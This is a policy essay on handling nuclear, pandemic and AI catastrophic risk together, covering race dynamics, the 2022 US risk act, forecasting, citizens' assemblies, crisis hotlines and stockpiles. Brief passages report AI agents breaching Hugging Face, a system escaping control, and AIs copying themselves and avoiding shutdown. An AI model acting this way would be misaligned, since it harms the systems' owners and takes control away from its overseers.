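A defender of Berlinski's view can reply that misreading a rival's intentions is itself a failure of judgement. In the trust dilemma, a government that wrongly expects its rival to race has good reason to race, so the error creates the incentive. The rival sees this and races too, which makes the original belief true. Historians who looked only at the result could conclude that neither side had a choice.

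The first atomic bomb is a partial example. American leaders feared that Germany would build one first, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite uncertainty about German progress as one reason the United States pressed ahead despite some scientists' safety concerns. Einstein said in 1947 that he would not have helped with the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. His fear was reasonable given what he knew, so the problem was a lack of information rather than careless thinking. Better information might have removed Einstein's motive, but the project's leaders continued after Germany's defeat, when they had other reasons to finish the bomb.

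Rendall and colleagues think that Americans may now be misreading China in this way. They argue that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were in a desperate race. But if American leaders keep describing a race, Chinese leaders may feel forced to join one.

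Some evidence does suggest that China is racing towards superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to work towards it, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than the government's, but a secret state programme might show few other signs. The belief that China is racing could therefore be a mistake, a reasonable guess or a convenient claim. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about the Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, which benefits when the government believes regulation would help a rival. A company can benefit from a mistaken belief without having invented it, as the Air Force did during the missile gap.

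Incentives can also make one group's misjudgement harm everyone. Rendall and colleagues warn of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for all of them. Suppose ten companies independently assess a dangerous AI system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to release. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Competition could raise this chance, because a company that wants to release its system first has less reason to check a favourable assessment.

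## What helps when several dangers must be handled at once?

A government that faces nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at once must correct its own errors and reach agreements with rivals. It must also decide whether to manage the three dangers together or separately.

### One problem or several

The dangers share some causes, such as hostility between the United States and China, so diplomacy that reduced it would help with all three. They also share some defences, such as emergency plans for feeding a city, which could be useful after a war or during a pandemic. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* treats such risks as a single class partly because one can set off another, and calls on public health workers to join the people who study them.

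A measure against one danger can make another worse, and separate offices might not notice. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term *response risk* for the chance that a response does more harm than good. The United States, for example, limits sales of advanced chips to China to protect its lead in AI. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and quickly turned to the chip controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). An office that dealt only with AI might consider the controls a success, even if they made China less willing to discuss nuclear weapons.

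Each danger takes different skills and different people to prevent. A virologist is not trained to check the software in a missile-warning system. Nine governments have nuclear weapons and a few companies build the most capable AI, but thousands of laboratories handle pathogens, so an agreement that covered one of these groups would do little about the others.

A general programme could also neglect the largest risk. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over a century at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. Suppose a general programme cut each risk by 5%, while an AI-only programme of the same cost cut the AI risk by 20%. Ignoring overlap, the general programme would remove about 0.7 percentage points of risk and the AI programme 2 points. The general programme would have to cut every risk by about 15% to do as well. If the AI risk were a third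 of Ord's estimate, a 10% cut would be enough. General measures therefore look better to someone who does not know which danger is largest.

Governments can combine shared and specialised measures. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies first build shared expertise so that they can check claims about AI without relying on the companies that make it. Specialised measures would then cover areas such as the security of AI models and their use in biology or in connection with nuclear weapons. The Federation also recommends preparing for failures, but warns that preparation should not excuse risks that governments could have prevented.

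### The American law of 2022

The United States has tried handling these dangers jointly. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the disaster agency, to report on all such threats within a year and then every ten years. *Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier version that would have created a committee of agencies to do this. The final Act, now part of the U.S. Code, instead has the two officials coordinate with more than a dozen departments and offices. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so an AI that took permanent control but kept people alive would count only as a global catastrophe.

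RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, made the first assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), it was published around the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline for reporting to Congress.

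Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They traced the changes to technology, weak international governance, failures of human development and interactions among the hazards, which separate studies of each hazard could easily have missed. The assessment also shows that the evidence is uneven.

| Danger | Likelihood, according to Willis and colleagues | Evidence |
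|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Engineered pandemic | No figure | Little |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling |

The Act called for expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, but the assessment deliberately does not focus on probabilities, and its summary gives no total. Because the evidence is so uneven, a total would have depended almost entirely on guesses about the last three rows.

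Willis and colleagues recommend planning for a danger once there is adequate evidence about it. By itself this advice would put asteroids ahead of AI, although they also call for plans that can adapt to uncertainty nobody can remove. Their list of possible measures includes stores of food and medicine for recovery from a nuclear war, but for recovery from an AI catastrophe it has only "not applicable", because how it would happen and what would follow are so uncertain. This seems too pessimistic, since people could eat from the same stores if an AI-driven cyberattack stopped food deliveries.

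The Act also requires a strategy for feeding, sheltering and protecting civilians in a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that essential infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments may barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. Ordinary emergency plans seldom cover such compound disasters. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its completion, and Congress must receive a report within another year. But the Act sets no deadline for the strategy itself, so any delay in completing it also delays the exercise and the report.

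There is no public sign that the government has finished the strategy or held the exercise, though it may have done some of this in private. So far the Act has produced a useful survey, but no evidence that Americans are better protected. FEMA's future has also been in doubt. President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). Other countries may be no further ahead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* argues that no government has made a systematic effort even to understand these risks.

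### Forecasting and structured disagreement

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events that will have a clear outcome by a fixed date. Organisers score the answers, so participants learn from their mistakes and organisers learn whose forecasts to trust. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a large tournament on world politics. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, gave forecasters short training in probability, put the best forecasters in teams and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Each of these steps improved accuracy.

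Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, report that such methods consistently beat individual experts on short- and medium-term questions. They also describe a prediction market that forecast rates of epidemic disease better than an extrapolation of past trends did. In a prediction market, people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts. Forecasting is one of the best-tested ways to improve judgement. It can help a government estimate whether a treaty will lapse next year, but it is much less help with extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the forecast or be paid for a correct bet.

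Forecasters who cannot check their answers might still learn from each other. Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely even after the Forecasting Research Institute's Persuasion Tournament, so the institute tried a more intensive discussion of AI alone and published the results in 2024. It chose 11 people who were worried about existential catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for *cruxes*, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would change their minds.

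| Group | Median risk of AI catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. One of the better cruxes was whether outside evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants expected that resolving even the best cruxes would close only a small part of the gap. The groups' estimates of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at roughly 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how quickly people will adapt, rather than whether it could ever be dangerous.

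The twenty-two participants were chosen for their strong views, so they are not a representative sample, and people with weaker opinions might converge more. Their discussion did identify evidence worth collecting, even though they did not agree. But two months of discussion among the best people would probably not give a minister a single agreed probability.

### Citizens' assemblies

Cremer and Kemp think specialists should not settle these questions alone, because few people share their moral views, and those views affect which risks they put first and which policies they recommend. They favour deliberative methods, in which ordinary people study a subject and discuss it before giving an opinion.

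A citizens' assembly is one such method. Organisers choose members by lot, usually to match the population in age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups over several weekends, and vote on recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended that the constitution should allow abortion, a subject that politicians had avoided for years. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

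Abortion is mainly a question of values, however, so the Irish result does not show that an assembly can estimate a danger. An experiment in Buenos Aires by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues gives some reason for hope. They asked 5,180 people factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had groups of five agree on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people's first guesses. But this may not hold for estimates of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has seen one and people can't draw on experience as they can when guessing the height of a building.

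A good recommendation may also have little effect. France convened 150 citizens in 2019 to propose climate policies, and President Macron promised to forward their proposals "without filter". The government and parliament later weakened or dropped many of them. A citizens' assembly takes months, so it could not advise during a crisis. It would be better suited to deciding beforehand how much risk the public will accept from a laboratory or an AI company, a question of values on which experts have no special authority.

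### Dissent among advisers

Leaders who have only days can still hear opposing views. Experiments broadly support George's preference for multiple advocacy over a devil's advocate. In 2002 the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had groups of managers choose between investments. Groups whose members really disagreed looked for more balanced information than groups that agreed, and a devil's advocate helped less than real disagreement.

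Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues later gave group members different facts about job candidates, so that nobody could identify the best one alone. Groups that began with disagreement chose the best candidate more often, even if no member had preferred that candidate at first. Disagreement therefore seems to help because it makes people share and examine more facts, and not only because someone may already support the right answer.

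These were hour-long tasks with little at stake, and a leader can ignore even well-organised dissent. After failing to foresee the Arab attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments. Israeli media later reported that the head of the unit had warned in September 2023 that Hamas might attack, and that senior officers did not act on the warnings before the attack of 7 October.

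### Collective intelligence as infrastructure

Yang and Sandberg propose improving *collective intelligence*, society's ability to combine what different people know. This is a more general remedy than a new procedure for advisers. They think it would help against every danger, as a balancing pole helps a tightrope walker against both a gust of wind and a twitch of the leg.

Much of the evidence comes from small groups. Anita Woolley and colleagues found that groups which did well at one kind of task, such as brainstorming, tended to do well at others, such as mathematics or negotiation. A single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. That factor depended more on how equally members shared speaking time and how well they read each other's feelings than on their individual intelligence. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that members' own intelligence explained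 most of a group's performance in their experiments.

Networks of strangers can also find things quickly. In an American government contest to locate ten weather balloons scattered across the United States, the winning team took under nine hours. It paid both the people who found balloons and the people who had recruited them, so everyone had a reason to spread the word. Yang and Sandberg suggest that similar networks could find carriers of a disease or dangerous objects. But the balloons were easy to recognise, and no one was trying to hide them. A search for infected people would also produce false reports and could put innocent people at risk.

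The main weakness of the evidence, as Yang and Sandberg recognise, is that most studies cover routine work such as brainstorming or medical diagnosis. Nobody knows how well the findings apply to urgent decisions with very high stakes. They also suggest that conflicting aims can become a strength, as in a school of fish, where each fish prefers its own direction but the school responds to more than any one fish can sense. But a fish gains by staying with the school, while a country in a prisoner's dilemma gains by refusing to cooperate, and better sharing of information would not remove that incentive.

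### More time to decide

Other measures are meant to limit the harm if people judge badly in a crisis. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast much less. Once officers had detected and assessed an attack, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch America's land-based missiles before they could be destroyed.

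A government can gain time to check whether an alarm is false by giving up the option of launching on a warning and relying on its submarines to retaliate if the attack proves real. Or it can change the weapons so nobody can launch them quickly, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles. If officers recognised half of the remaining false alarms every ten minutes, half would still look real after ten minutes, but only 1 in 64 would after an hour.

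Those numbers are invented, but people do need time to check real warnings. In November 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a large Soviet attack because a training program had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing, and dismissed the alarm within about six minutes. A more confusing fault could easily have taken longer to explain than a president would have had to decide how to respond.

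Critics object that rivals would rush to make their weapons ready again in a crisis, and that whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. This is a serious objection to separating warheads from missiles, but a much weaker one to a policy of waiting before launching, because the weapons stay ready. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and several hundred missiles off alert, and the Soviet Union took similar steps in response. No race to reverse these steps followed, but the Cold War was ending, so this was an easy test. The case for more decision time therefore rests mainly on reasoning and past false alarms, though both support it well.

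### Hotlines and the channel for AI incidents

Washington and Moscow have had a direct communications link since 1963. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why the aircraft were there. This may have prevented a misunderstanding, though nobody can know what Soviet leaders would have done without the message.

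A hotline fails if nobody answers. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts for hours. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A government can also receive a message and fail to pass it to the people who need it. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alert went up to President Yeltsin.

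The United States and China are now trying to set up a similar channel for AI. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, although talks in Switzerland had failed earlier that year. In May 2026, after Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments, officials explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel. Trump and Xi agreed on one in late September.

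VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on what might set off an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to set off an alert.

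The breach of Hugging Face shows why both steps are difficult. OpenAI took a week after the attack to trace it to its own agents, so even with a warning channel in place, it could not have raised the alarm sooner. If each of OpenAI's later warnings to more than 100 organisations had also led to an alert, Chinese officials might have stopped reading the alerts, but a high threshold for sending them could hold back the one that mattered. A government may also hesitate to reveal that its most advanced system has escaped control, because a rival would learn from the warning what the system can do and how badly its makers guard it.

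Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel could plausibly help, but it has not yet been used, and its closest precedents have a mixed record.

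After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The wording is also vague enough to cover an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds and so hardly makes the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

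### Food and clean air

Food stores and air filters work even if leaders disagree about what has gone wrong, as long as they are in place beforehand. Finland, for example, keeps enough grain in reserve to feed its people for at least six months. If a nuclear winter halved harvests and people ate as usual, six months of food would cover the shortage for a year, but if harvests fell by 90%, it would last less than seven months. Since the cold could continue for years, the reserve would mainly give people time to change what they grow and eat.

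Some researchers want to go further and prepare foods that need little or no sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Companies already make some of these, so the chemistry works. Nobody has shown that factories could produce enough of them within months of a war, when fuel, spare parts and workers might all be scarce. Converting one paper mill or chemical plant as a trial would be a cheap way to learn more.

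The evidence for cleaning indoor air is better. Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in a Lima hospital to guinea pigs. Of the animals that breathed untreated air, 35% became infected, compared with 9.5% of those that breathed air drawn while ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. In schools near Philadelphia in the early 1940s, far fewer children caught measles if their classrooms had such lamps. Later school trials found little benefit, perhaps because the children infected one another on buses and at home.

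Lamps and filters should therefore slow many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones, but most places where people meet would need them. They would do much less against a mirror bacterium that also spread through soil and water. Unlike most defences against rare disasters, they would also be useful in ordinary years, because they would reduce colds and influenza, and voters might notice that.

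A stockpile gives no such daily benefit, and governments can let it run down. The United States distributed tens of millions of protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived eleven years later.
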